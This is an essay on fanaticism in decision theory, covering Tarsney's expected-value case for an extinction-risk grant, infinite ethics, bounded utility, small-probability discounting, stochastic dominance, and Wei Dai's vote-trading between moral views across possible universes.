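In the cubic growth model, settlers leave in about the year 3000 and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people. With *v*ˢ for the annual value per star and *n*(*t*) for the number of stars reached, the expected value is

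*p* × ∫ [*v*ᴱ + *v*ˢ*n*(*t*)] *e*⁻ʳᵗ d*t*.

The settled volume grows with the cube of time, and the benefit lasts about 1/*r* years on average. As long as the settlers remain within the Milky Way, the total benefit is therefore roughly proportional to 1/*r*⁴. If such events are ten times rarer, the grant is about 10,000 times as valuable. The table gives the grant's value as a multiple of the health programmes' value.

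| Average time between such events | Humanity stays home | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.01 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The grant beats the health programmes if these events are more than about 7,400 years apart in the cubic growth model, or 83 million years apart in the steady-state model. Tarsney deliberately chose a low *p*. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in 10 million, as one estimate he cites implies, every figure in the table would be 5 million times higher.

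Nobody knows which row applies, so Tarsney assigns credences that he regards as safe minimums. He gives 1 in 1,000 to humanity ever settling other stars. If it does, he gives 1 in 1,000 to the events being at least a million years apart, and one in a million to Dyson spheres allowing each star to support 10²⁵ people. He gives 1 in 100 to ships reaching 80% of the speed of light, but this hardly changes the result. He assigns the remaining credence to a steady state, with an event every 1,000 years on average.

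| Optimistic assumptions included | Joint credence | Value compared with health programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| Settlement and stability | 1 in a million | 47 |
| Settlement and Dyson spheres | 1 in a billion | 1,100 |
| Settlement, stability and Dyson spheres | 1 in a trillion | 160 billion |

Nearly all the grant's expected value comes from a future with a credence of one in a trillion. The chance that the grant both prevents extinction and leads to this future is about 2 in 10²⁶. But the grant would still be 47 times as good as the health programmes if we left out that future and every other combination with a credence below one in 10 million. Raising the cutoff to one in 100,000 would make it almost worthless by comparison.

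These results depend heavily on credences that are hard to justify. Tarsney thinks a pessimist may have to rely on possibilities with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, while an optimist might have to ignore possibilities with a joint probability of 10⁻⁸ or more before preferring the health programmes. One referee suggested a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for Dyson spheres and fast ships. Tarsney considers this overconfident, since both seem feasible and future people would have understandable reasons to build them.

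None of this requires new laws of physics. Tarsney deliberately leaves out faster-than-light travel, time loops, computers that complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, and civilizations that last forever. He expects that including them would strengthen the expected-value case for longtermism but worsen the worry about fanaticism. Suppose someone who accepts the last row gives one chance in 10²⁰ to laws that allow such things, and thinks they would make the future in that row 10³⁰ times as valuable. The expected value of that possibility would then be 10 billion times that of everything else in the calculation.

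### Infinite prizes

Accepting fanaticism for finite prizes leads to the same attitude towards infinite ones. Infinitely many blissful lives are better than any finite number, so a chance of creating them is better than an equal chance of creating finitely many. Wilkinson justifies this step by stochastic dominance. Russell argues in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* that the usual version of that principle is wrong for infinite values. But if both prizes depend on the same event, the step requires only that a gamble gets better when one possible outcome improves and the rest stay the same. Any chance of an infinite good then outweighs every finite good, an attitude Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession.

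Yet expected value theory can't recommend the positronium research on these grounds. A child saved by a bednet might grow up to invent positronium computing, so the two options tie. If infinite suffering is also possible, they can't be compared.

*Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) shows that the problem arises even if nobody can ever create infinite value. Cosmological evidence suggests that the universe is probably infinite, in which case it almost certainly contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Adding or removing a finite number changes neither total. If the aim is to make the total as good as possible, causing a holocaust is then no worse than preventing one. Even a small credence in such a universe makes the expected totals the same for every act.

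Someone offered an eternity in heaven can escape a similar problem by denying that they want it infinitely more than anything else, but a person who values a world by adding up the lives in it can't say the same about infinitely many lives. Bostrom therefore considers changing how people add up value, which parts of the world they count, and how they choose between acts.

One way to change the addition is to compare worlds place by place. Suppose every day of an immortal life has a value of 2 in one world. In another, every day has a value of 1 except the second, which has a value of 3. Both totals are infinite, but the first world is ahead over any finite set of at least three days, so it seems better. When each world is ahead in infinitely many places, the result can depend on the order of counting. Suppose one world has values 3, 2, 3, 2, … and another has 4, 0, 4, 0, …. Counting the days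 in order favours the first, which gains one unit every two days. Counting three odd-numbered days for every even-numbered one favours the second. The natural order of days could settle the matter, but people have no natural order to use when worlds are compared person by person.

Averaging doesn't help, because a finite change leaves the average over an infinite universe the same. Another option is to use the hyperreals, a number system in which adding 1 to an infinite number makes it larger. Finite acts can then change the total, but the total can again depend on the order in which the values are added.

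People could instead count only the effects of their own acts, as Sandberg and Manheim do. This removes the paralysis caused by distant galaxies, but it doesn't help with Dyson's Wager, where the act itself might have infinite effects.

One could break the tie in Dyson's Wager by choosing the act for which the probability of infinite good exceeds that of infinite bad by the most, and considering finite values only if these differences are equal. Under this rule, however, an advantage of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ would outweigh any finite number of lives. This is a form of fanaticism, and Bostrom lists avoiding fanaticism among the tests for a good solution. The rule is also very hard to apply, because the donor would have to know whether $2,000 of research or one child's survival does more to make infinite good likely, and whether positronium computers would run blissful minds or miserable ones.

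People could also ignore infinite possibilities when they make decisions. That restores ordinary comparisons, but it doesn't remove the pull of speculative physics. If the positronium computers could support only 10²⁰⁰ lives, a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success would still have an expected value of 10¹⁰⁰ lives, compared with one life from the bednets.

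## Bounded utility and ignoring small probabilities

Someone who would rather buy the bednets than fund the positronium research can change the calculation by either limiting how much the prize counts or treating its tiny probability as zero.

### A ceiling on utility

Bounded utility is a measure of value for decisions that never exceeds a fixed ceiling, however much good there is. A simple version gives a future with *n* happy lives the utility

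*u*(*n*) = 1 − *e*^(−*n*/*k*),

where *k* sets the point at which extra lives begin to add much less. When *n* is far below *k*, utility is close to *n*/*k*, so twice as many lives count for about twice as much. At *n* = *k* it is 0.63, at 5*k* it is 0.993, and it never exceeds 1. The decision-maker then maximizes expected utility instead of the expected number of lives.

With *k* = 10⁶⁰, saving one life for certain has a utility of 10⁻⁶⁰. Research with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success has an expected utility of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰, however large the benefit, so the bednets are the better choice. But a *k* this large still allows some very unlikely bets. If the chance of success were 1 in 10⁵⁰, a large enough benefit would make the research 10 billion times as good as saving one life.

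How much new physics matters also depends on where utility is bounded. Suppose known physics allows 10⁵⁸ lives, and someone has 1% credence in laws that would allow 10⁹⁰.

| *k* | Utility of 10⁵⁸ lives | Utility of 10⁹⁰ lives | Share of expected utility from the 1% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵⁰ | About 1 | About 1 | 1% |
| 10⁶⁰ | About 0.01 | About 1 | 50% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻¹⁰ | All but 1 part in 10³⁰ |

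In the middle row, the 1% credence in new physics contributes 0.01 × 1 to expected utility, about as much as the 0.99 × 0.01 from known physics. In the first row, the known endowment is enough to reach the ceiling, so new physics hardly matters. In the last row, both futures are far below the ceiling, so the calculation behaves like ordinary expected value.

A ceiling on utility can also shrink disagreements about remote possibilities. The two people described earlier agreed about thousandfold and millionfold increases in resources but not about larger ones, so one expected an infinite amount and the other about 18,000 times the known amount. If *k* is 100 times the known amount, their expected utilities differ by less than 1%. More than four-fifths of the total comes from the chance of a thousandfold increase, and the history of physics provides at least a little evidence about that chance.

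Decision theory also supports bounded utility. Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require it. Most objections to bounded utility come from ethics.

### Caution near the ceiling

With *k* = 10⁵⁰, someone who could create 10⁵² lives for certain would refuse any larger number if it meant a risk of failure above 4 in 10⁴⁴. Beckstead and Thomas call this attitude timidity, and it can also affect gambles with ordinary probabilities. In an example that Kosonen adapts from theirs, a coin toss decides between many happy lives and a headache. Suppose the first option offers 10⁵⁸ lives on heads and one headache on tails, and the second offers 10⁹⁰ lives on heads and two headaches on tails. The utilities of 10⁵⁸ and 10⁹⁰ lives are both so close to the upper bound that the extra headache outweighs the difference between them,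 so bounded utility favours the first option.

Kosonen also shows that a bounded measure of total well-being sometimes recommends an option that is better for no one and worse for some. Suppose 10⁵² people can each have either one century of life for certain or a 99% chance of two centuries and otherwise none, with the same outcome for everyone. Anyone who wants the most expected years prefers the gamble. But with *k* = 10⁵⁰ centuries, the certain option has a utility of almost exactly 1 and the gamble 0.99, so bounded utility recommends the certain option.

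The formula above has no floor, so a tiny chance of enough suffering could still dominate a decision. A floor would prevent this, but then further suffering would count for less the more there already was. Beckstead and Thomas find this less plausible than a ceiling on good, because additional years of misery don't seem to become less bad.

A defender of bounded utility can reply to the cases about happy lives by raising *k*. If *k* were 10⁹⁵, utility would be almost proportional to the number of lives up to 10⁹³, the limit that follows from Krauss and Starkman's ceiling on computation. The headache case would then arise only if known physics were wrong. But the known endowment of 10⁵⁸ lives would have a utility of 10⁻³⁷, and a one-in-a-trillion credence in physics that allowed 10⁹⁷ lives would outweigh it by a factor of 10²⁵. A *k* high enough to avoid timidity about goods that known physics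 may allow therefore lets speculative physics dominate.

But a low ceiling doesn't weaken the case for preventing extinction. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney points out that a sure benefit adds little to a world already near the ceiling, so bounded utility can favour even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing that world over the sure benefit. Suppose *k* is 10⁵⁰, survival would lead to 10⁵⁸ lives, and the chance of extinction is 50%. Saving one life whether or not extinction occurs adds about 5 × 10⁻⁵¹ to expected utility. Reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10³⁰ adds 10⁻³⁰, which is 2 × 10²⁰ times as much.

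### Lives in distant places and in the past

Beckstead and Thomas object that under bounded utility, the value of helping people here can depend on how many happy people live in galaxies nobody can reach. If the universe already contains enough good lives to bring total utility near its upper bound, more lives add almost nothing. They find it implausible that ending extreme poverty would be trivial because things had gone well elsewhere long ago.

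The exponential formula avoids part of this objection. If *b* happy lives exist elsewhere, they multiply the difference between any two of our options by *e*^(−*b*/*k*). This does not change the ranking of the options, so the formula satisfies background independence. The same is true when *b* is uncertain, as long as it is statistically independent of what our options achieve and the averages are finite.

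Undiscovered physics breaks that independence, because the same laws hold everywhere. Suppose *k* is 10⁶⁰ and one distant civilization creates as many lives as physics allows. Under known physics it creates 10⁵⁸, which reduces the value of our efforts by about 1%. Under laws that allow 10⁹⁰ lives, its existence multiplies the value of our efforts by *e*^(−10³⁰), which is practically zero. The new laws accounted for half of the expected utility at stake when we were alone, but they account for almost none if this civilization exists. The weight of new physics therefore depends on whether anyone else exists to use it, even beyond our horizon.

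The past can have the same effect. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report a long and happy past but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide its horrors. One policy would help everyone alive if the records are true, and another would help only a few people if they are fake. Bounded utility can favour the second policy because, if the records are true, the past is already so good that helping everyone adds almost no utility. A defender of bounded utility might accept this result, since the bound also limits how much any improbable conspiracy can contribute to expected utility.

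Another reply is to count only what an act changes, as Sandberg and Manheim do. This excludes distant galaxies and the past, but it applies the ceiling separately to each decision. If ten grants each create 10⁵⁰ lives and *k* is 10⁵⁰, their separate utilities add up to 6.3, while a single programme that does the same work has a utility of just under 1. The value of the work then depends on how the funders divide it into decisions.

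### Uncertainty about the ceiling

No measurement could establish *k*, so a careful person will spread credence over several values. Suppose they are almost certain that *k* is 10⁵⁰ but give one chance in a million to 10¹⁰⁰. To average the two views, they need a common scale, and there are at least two natural choices:

- If one life counts equally on both views, the lower ceiling is worth 10⁵⁰ lives. A future of 10⁹⁰ lives is worth 10⁹⁰ on the other view, or 10⁸⁴ after multiplying by one in a million. The view they almost certainly reject decides what they do.
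- If the two ceilings count equally, the view with the higher ceiling can change expected utility by at most one part in a million. A single life is then worth 10⁵⁰ times as much on one view as on the other.

People who handle moral uncertainty by maximizing expected value across moral views bring back the fanaticism they may have avoided within each view (Baker 2024, *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*). Beckstead and Thomas similarly argue that someone who handles uncertainty about value with expected utility theory must be reckless if they have any credence in recklessness. Scaling every view to the same range prevents this, but that is an extra assumption that none of the views implies. The problem may not arise if people make decisions by modeling a bargain between the views instead of averaging them.

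### Where to put a threshold

Small-probability discounting treats outcomes below some probability threshold as impossible. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in 1714 as an answer to the St. Petersburg game. Among its recent defenders, Bradley Monton thinks people should ignore tiny probabilities, while Nicholas Smith thinks doing so is permitted but not required.

Kosonen collects several suggested thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because he estimated this as a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, because he thought nobody would worry about it. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion but thinks the choice is partly subjective. The table applies all three to probabilities from earlier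 sections.

| Possibility | Probability | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody could cause vacuum decay | 25% | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Theory B, which allows faster-than-light travel | 1% | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Settlement, stability and Dyson spheres | 1 in a trillion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| A $1 million grant prevents extinction | 2 in 10¹⁴ | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
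| The grant prevents extinction and leads to the one-in-a-trillion future | 2 in 10²⁶ | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Positronium research succeeds | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

Credences of 1% to 25% in unusual physics are far above every threshold, so the rule removes only the least likely cases and doesn't change the choice between Machine A and Machine B. The rule must also apply to a probability that already includes model uncertainty. A calculated risk of 1 in 10⁶⁰⁶ is no reason to ignore vacuum decay if the calculation has a 1% chance of being wrong.

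A threshold also does not prevent unlikely outcomes above it from dominating the expected value. In the earlier example, each thousandfold increase in resources was a tenth as likely as the one before, and the expected amount was infinite. Suppose someone ignores every amount whose probability of being reached or exceeded is below the threshold. The expected amount is then about 91 million times the known amount with Buffon's threshold, 9 billion times with Condorcet's and 10³⁰ times with Monton's. In each case, the largest amount still counted accounts for about 99% of the expected amount.

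The devil's tickets show the same weakness. With Monton's threshold, someone who otherwise maximizes expected years of life would make about 35,200 of the 50,000 trades and end with about a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of surviving the night. With bounded utility and *k* = 10⁶⁰ years, they would stop after 61 trades, with a 94% chance of surviving. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes applying the discounting twice, on the assumption that the drop in probability at each trade is below the threshold. But the first trades each lower the probability by about 0.1%, which is ten times Buffon's threshold, so this reply works only with a higher threshold than any of the three.

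The rule also gives extreme importance to small differences in probability near the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance of 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance of one life if the first probability is just below the threshold and the second just above it, even if the two differ by only a few trillionths of a percent. Making the threshold vague softens this jump, but then the rule gives no clear answer near the threshold.

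### Dividing outcomes and adding up risks

The simplest form of the rule ignores each outcome whose probability is below a threshold, so the answer depends on how finely people divide the outcomes. Suppose someone gives a 1% credence to laws that nobody has conceived and divides it equally among 10¹⁵ possible sets of laws. Each set has a probability of 10⁻¹⁷, below even Monton's threshold, so the rule ignores them all. If the person instead treats "new laws" as one possibility, that possibility has a probability of 1% and counts in full.

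Kosonen suggests grouping outcomes that have the same utility. Beckstead and Thomas offer another fix, tail discounting, which ranks an act's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores both ends, up to a fixed probability, except to break ties. Splitting an outcome into several equally good ones then changes nothing.

This repair changes the verdict on extinction. The grant in the table has a 2 in 10¹⁴ chance of making the difference between survival and extinction. A version of the rule applied to that chance can ignore it. But if survival and extinction are each fairly likely, neither lies entirely in a tail, and Tarsney notes that tail discounting then values a small reduction in the risk just as expected value does. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* argues that small-probability discounting does not undermine longtermism. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities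 of vast utilities*, adds that a rule strict enough to undermine longtermist projects would probably also undermine voting, seatbelts and safer nuclear reactors. The chance of a fatal crash on any one drive, for example, is much less than 1 in 10,000.

Versions that apply the threshold to each actor's chance of making a difference can lead every member of a group to ignore effects that would exceed the threshold if combined. If the grant's effect is proportional to its size, a donation of less than $25,000 has a chance of making a difference that is below Monton's threshold. Forty donors giving $25,000 each would count their effect, while 100 donors giving $10,000 each would all ignore theirs, although both groups give $1 million. The same problem arises with risks. Under Condorcet's threshold, each of the 100 million settlements in the earlier example would ignore its own one-in-a-billion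 risk of causing vacuum decay, although their combined risk is about 10% in the first century.

Kosonen considers asking what the whole group can achieve. This solves both cases, but it makes a donor's duty depend on how many others face the same choice, including people far away whom the donor can't affect.

### Paying to be stopped

Ignoring small probabilities can also lead people to pay for something they could have had for free. Suppose they ignore probabilities below one in a billion, and an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a new physical effect. Anyone who finds the effect can use it either to save 1,000 lives for certain or to take a one-in-10,000 chance of creating 10²⁰ lives.

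Before the experiment, when the experimenter is deciding whether to look for new physics, the chance of reaching the enormous prize is only 1 in 10 billion, so under the rule it counts for nothing. The one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000 lives does count. After a discovery, the gamble's probability is well above the threshold, and the experimenter would take it. They would therefore pay before the experiment for a contract that forbids the gamble later, even though nothing would stop them from simply declining it when the time came.

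Philosophers call such a sequence of choices a money pump, and Kosonen regards it as one of the hardest problems for every version of the rule. It generally arises because combining gambles in stages can push any probability below the threshold. But fanatics are vulnerable to money pumps too, so money pumps can't settle the choice between the two positions. In one of Kosonen's examples, a fanatic owns a St. Petersburg game with an extra life added to each prize. They know that once they see the result, whatever it is, they will pay $100 to swap it for a new game without the extra life, so they pay $50 now to avoid the offer.

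### Probabilities that no evidence could overcome

A threshold would be less arbitrary if it followed from how people learn. Sandberg and Manheim imagine Robert choosing between $1 for certain and a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. If he took the gamble and won, he would struggle to believe it, because a bank statement can be forged and checking it twice adds almost no evidence. Even evidence that favoured a win by 10⁵⁰ to 1 would leave the probability that he had won at 10⁻⁵⁰. They find it absurd to give up a certain gain for something he could never conclude had happened.

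They then limit the strength of any possible evidence, generously, to odds equal to the number of quantum states of the visible universe, about 10 to the power of 4 × 10¹²². They say that if an outcome is so improbable that no evidence within this limit could make it believable, its probability has no meaning for decisions. This gives them a minimum probability, which they need to represent lexical preferences with finite numbers.

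The limit barely restrains speculation about physics. It permits probabilities of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and even one in a googolplex. It also rests on known physics, so it can't rule out that known physics is wrong. A one-in-a-trillion credence in laws that allow infinite value is far above the limit.

The evidence that people can realistically obtain might set a stricter limit. If Robert has a one-in-a-trillion chance of hallucinating a win or falling for a perfect fraud, nothing he sees can favour a real win by more than a trillion to one. But the limit depends on the kind of claim as well as its probability. Any particular sequence of 333 coin tosses has a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, yet watching the tosses is enough to convince anyone that it occurred. Errors in perception are spread over countless possible sequences, whereas frauds and delusions about money tend to involve a large win.

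The argument also assumes that a rational observer could be convinced of any possible outcome, which is false for the outcomes that matter most here. After vacuum decay, nobody would be left to see the evidence, and no donor today will ever learn whether people live in distant galaxies in a trillion years. People can still have good reasons to care about outcomes they can never confirm.

Finally, if no observation could change someone's mind, their initial probability may have been too low. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion about the mugger who tears open the sky. Robert could dismiss the gamble under Sandberg and Manheim's reasoning, but under Yudkowsky's he should reconsider the figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

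### What stochastic dominance requires

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) proposes a decision rule with no fixed cap on utility or threshold for ignoring small probabilities. An act is permissible unless another available act stochastically dominates it. This rule seems far too weak. It would allow either a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives or a 51% chance of saving 10, because neither option dominates the other.

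Uncertainty about everything else in the world makes the rule much stricter. Take a gamble that saves two lives on heads and costs one on tails. Let *B* be the value the world contains anyway. For any total *x*, the gamble

- raises the chance of reaching *x* by ½ × P(*x* − 2 ≤ *B* < *x*), because heads can lift the total to *x*
- lowers it by ½ × P(*x* ≤ *B* < *x* + 1), because tails can drag the total below *x*.

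The first range is twice as wide as the second. If the probability density of *B* never changes by more than a factor of two across any interval of three lives, the gain is at least as large as the loss at every *x*. The gamble then dominates doing nothing, so refusing it is irrational.

Tarsney tests how closely this follows expected value. He supposes that someone is 95% sure that *B* lies within 500 lives of its central value, and considers gambles with a 50% chance of losing one life.

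| Possible benefit | Expected value favours the gamble above | The rule requires it above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 lives | 0.025% | 0.3% |

The two standards require nearly the same probability for the small prize. For the large prize, the rule requires a probability 12 times as high as the other standard does, as if the prize were only about 166 lives. Uncertainty about the background therefore acts like a cap on how much a prize can contribute, roughly equal to the width of that uncertainty.

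If that uncertainty spans *s* lives, the rule requires giving up a certainty of saving one life for a long shot only if the long shot's probability is at least about 1/*s*, however large the prize. Tarsney considers a billion lives a conservative figure for *s*, which puts the threshold at one in a billion or lower. At probabilities around 10⁻³⁰, he finds it more plausible that people may choose the sure thing. Below the threshold, the rule permits either choice, so a donor may fund positronium research but doesn't have to.

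The threshold depends on cosmology because the number of inhabited worlds depends on the size of the universe. Astronomers have a lower limit on that size but no upper one. Tarsney uses a prior under which the chance of exceeding a given volume falls with the volume's two-thirds power, so making the volume 1,000 times larger reduces the chance only 100-fold. The wider the range of possible universes, the more long shots the rule requires. The $1 million grant has a 2 in 10¹⁴ chance of preventing extinction, and the alternative is 10,000 years of healthy life. For the rule to require the grant, the uncertainty would have to span roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ healthy years, about what 6 billion people would live through in 80 million years. Other civilizations could easily account for that much uncertainty.

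Tarsney accepts that the rule may require some gambles that seem fanatical. He thinks the case for stochastic dominance is much stronger than our intuitions about such gambles, and that we should therefore change our minds about them. How to apply the rule to an infinite universe is an open problem, though he notes that infinite universes are at least as much of a problem for expected value.

The argument requires the background to be independent of what the act achieves, which creates a particular problem for bets on undiscovered physics. Laws that would let our descendants create 10⁹⁰ lives would also help any other civilization. Suppose every universe with such laws already contains more than some amount of value. Research that adds value only under those laws can't raise the chance of reaching any total below that amount, whereas saving a child can. The research then doesn't dominate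 the bednets, however much value it could add, and the donor may choose either.

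## Bargaining between small and large possible universes

Averaging over moral views can let speculation about enormous stakes determine the conclusion. If people instead imagine the views bargaining, speculation about physics can have the opposite effect, because learning that the universe is smaller than it might have been could give people little reason to care about its far future.

### A parliament of moral views

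*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes that people who are unsure about ethics do what an imaginary parliament would decide. Each moral view sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, so a view with 30% credence gets 30 of 100 seats. Before voting, the delegates may suggest compromises and trade votes on one issue for votes on another. Bostrom came up with the idea in 2006 and developed it with Ord.

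Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30% to a view that counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to one that forbids pork. If she followed the view she finds most credible, she would eat the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would eat the linguine. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

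To encourage such compromises, they let the delegates believe that a lottery will pick the winning option, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group can then affect the outcome, so larger groups have a reason to offer it something. In reality the option with the most votes wins, so Kira never acts on a proposal that nearly all her delegates reject.

A view doesn't get more seats in the parliament because it implies that more is at stake. Suppose someone has 1% credence that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person. If they averaged across views, this one could determine most of what they do. In the parliament, it has one delegate in 100, who can only choose which votes to fight for. The drawback is that the parliament can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

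### Trading votes across possible universes

In 2014 Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory on the forum LessWrong, noticed that delegates could also trade votes between possible universes. He began with two people who don't know how much computation the universe allows. Tom wants to maximize total well-being, and Eve cares mostly about her own near future. They think the universe is equally likely to allow 10¹²⁰ operations, roughly Krauss and Starkman's ceiling, or a number far too large to write out. They agree that Tom will give Eve his entire $1 million if the universe is small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is large. Tom accepts because, by his standards, money could do much more good in the large universe.

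Dai then applied this to the delegates in one person's parliament:

1. While unlimited computation still seems possible, the person has some credence in a view that cares about total value and some in views that care little about the size of the universe.
2. Delegates for the total view would much rather have influence in a large universe than in a small one. The others value it about equally in both.
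3. Both sides therefore gain if the total-view delegates give up votes in the small universe for extra votes in the large one.
4. The universe now seems to allow only about 10¹²⁰ operations.
5. If the delegates had made this trade, those who care about total value would have little say today.

Dai still cared about astronomical waste, so he presented this as a puzzle. Either his delegates had failed to make an obvious bargain, or he should behave as if they had made it and stop caring.

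A numerical example shows why both sides would agree. Suppose the total view and a near-term view each have 50% credence, and the two universes are equally likely. Near-term delegates value each percentage point of influence over the person's efforts at 1 in either universe. Total-view delegates value it at 1 in the small universe and 10³⁰ in the large one.

| | Small universe | Large universe | Near-term delegates expect | Total-view delegates expect |
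|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50% each | 50% each | 50 | 2.5 × 10³¹ |
| Trade | 100% near-term | 10% near-term, 90% total | 55 | 4.5 × 10³¹ |

Both sides expect to gain from the trade. If the universe turns out to be small, the person spends nothing on the far future for the sake of total value, even though 10¹²⁰ operations could support an enormous number of lives.

Even if the large universe had a probability of only one in a million, total-view delegates would give up all their influence in the small universe for an extra 10⁻²² of a percentage point in the large one. The parliament keeps extreme views from gaining seats, but a remote possibility in physics can still determine how the delegates use their seats.

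In practice, observations never prove that the universe is small. Suppose they were equally likely to point either way, and the ones we have leave a one-in-a-million chance that the universe is large. A percentage point of influence is then worth 10⁻⁶ × 10³⁰ = 10²⁴ to the total-view delegates, instead of the 1 it would be worth if the universe were certainly small. They would have valued it a million times more if the observations had pointed to a large universe, so they would still have wanted to trade. But if the observations we have left a 50% chance of a large universe, the factor would be only two, and swapping influence point for point would raise the value they expect by a third instead of nearly doubling it. Doubts about the 10¹²⁰ ceiling therefore weaken the argument but don't reverse it.

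### Honouring a deal nobody made

The obvious objection is that no delegates ever met, so no one owes anyone anything. Someone who now believes the universe is small can therefore ask what each view recommends given that belief and give the total view its full share of seats.

Acting as if the trade had happened requires something like updateless decision theory, which Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An updateless agent chooses the policy that does best across all the situations it might have faced, weighted by their initial probabilities, and sticks to it after learning which situation is real. Under most other decision theories, an agent learns the facts first and then chooses the best act.

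The standard test case is counterfactual mugging, which *Timeline of decision theory* credits to Vladimir Nesov in March 2009. In Dai's version, an agent has $100 and a fair coin is tossed. On heads, someone asks the agent for the $100. On tails, a reliable predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way. Paying is therefore the better policy before the toss, even though an agent that sees heads loses $100 by paying.

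*Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that agents following the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, would agree to pay if asked before the coin toss but refuse once the coin has landed. An updateless agent pays even then. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, learning which way the coin fell changes nothing for such an agent, because its choice still affects both possible universes and they still have equal weight. In Dai's trade, the small universe corresponds to heads. The total-view delegates pay in the small universe because the same policy would have given them more influence in the large one.

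One weakness of this analogy is that the mugger's predictor makes the payment on tails depend on what the agent would do on heads, while no predictor checks how people in a small universe treat their total-view delegates. The small-universe and large-universe cases are linked only by one person following the same policy in both. A person could instead favour the near-term view in a small universe and divide influence equally in a large one, and the total-view delegates would then gain nothing from the arrangement.

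It is also unclear how much knowledge the person should set aside. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of such choices as cooperation with one's past self. On that reading, people who learned about dark energy at school have no deal to honour, because they never had a past self who expected unlimited computation. A fully updateless person would go back further, to a prior that includes no physics, and would have to decide without the help of any observation how likely an unlimited universe seemed from there.

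Dai himself writes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he isn't sure the theory is on the right track, and he lists unsolved problems with it. One is that it assumes agents can inspect their own source code, which humans can't do. Another is that it leaves no room for values that refer to oneself, such as Eve's egoism, so the theory that would bind Tom to the bargain doesn't straightforwardly apply to Eve.

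Newberry and Ord's version of the parliament would rarely produce the trade. They recommend convening it for particular decisions with well-defined options, and by then the delegates can no longer bargain over the large universe. They acknowledge that separate sessions can lead to a series of decisions that every view considers worse than some other series. A single session covering a whole lifetime would avoid this, but nobody could work out what it would decide. It would also need rules for handling changes in a person's credence in the moral views.

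### Whether the other side could pay

Near-term delegates promise more effort for the far future if the universe is large, but human nature may prevent them from delivering it. People who sacrifice most of their comfort for a distant goal may become worse at pursuing it. If extra effort is impossible, the total-view delegates would get nothing in return for their votes, so they should keep them.

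A partial limit wouldn't rule out the trade. Suppose a person can devote at most 60% of their effort to the far future. The near-term delegates can then hand over only 10 percentage points in the large universe. The total-view delegates still expect 3 × 10³¹ instead of 2.5 × 10³¹, and the near-term delegates expect 70 instead of 50. The objection succeeds only if a person couldn't do more for the far future in a large universe than they would without a deal.

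Ordinary reasoning may also produce part of Dai's result, without an imaginary deal to honour. A donor who divides money equally between present and future causes might give more to the future after learning that the universe is large, and less after learning that it is small, because the opportunities have changed. Even in a small universe, the donor need not stop giving to the future altogether, because 10¹²⁰ operations still offer a lot to anyone who cares about total value.

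Deals about facts that are still unknown avoid the main objection, because people can make them now. Delegates could agree to give the total view more influence if dark energy eventually vanishes and less if it stays constant. They would need a reliable way to tell which is true, which would give them a reason to fund cosmology research. The person would still have to keep the agreement after losing the bet.

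### Trade between people and between universes

A bargain between moral views could divide influence over people as well as over universes. Suppose the least influential three-quarters of people produce 38% of humanity's total impact. The bargain could assign those people to a view that values only whether each person behaves well, and the most influential quarter to the total view. Compared with an equal split of everyone, this would raise the first view's share of what it values from 50% to 75%, and the total view's share from 50% to 62%. Ordinary people would then mostly follow moral rules, while leaders would maximize welfare.

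If the parliament included more views, total-view delegates might not get influence over the largest universes either. Delegates for a view on which value grows exponentially with resources would give up even more for that influence, leaving total-view delegates with medium-sized universes. There might be less competition for infinite universes than one would expect, since delegates who can't rank infinite outcomes have little use for influence over them.

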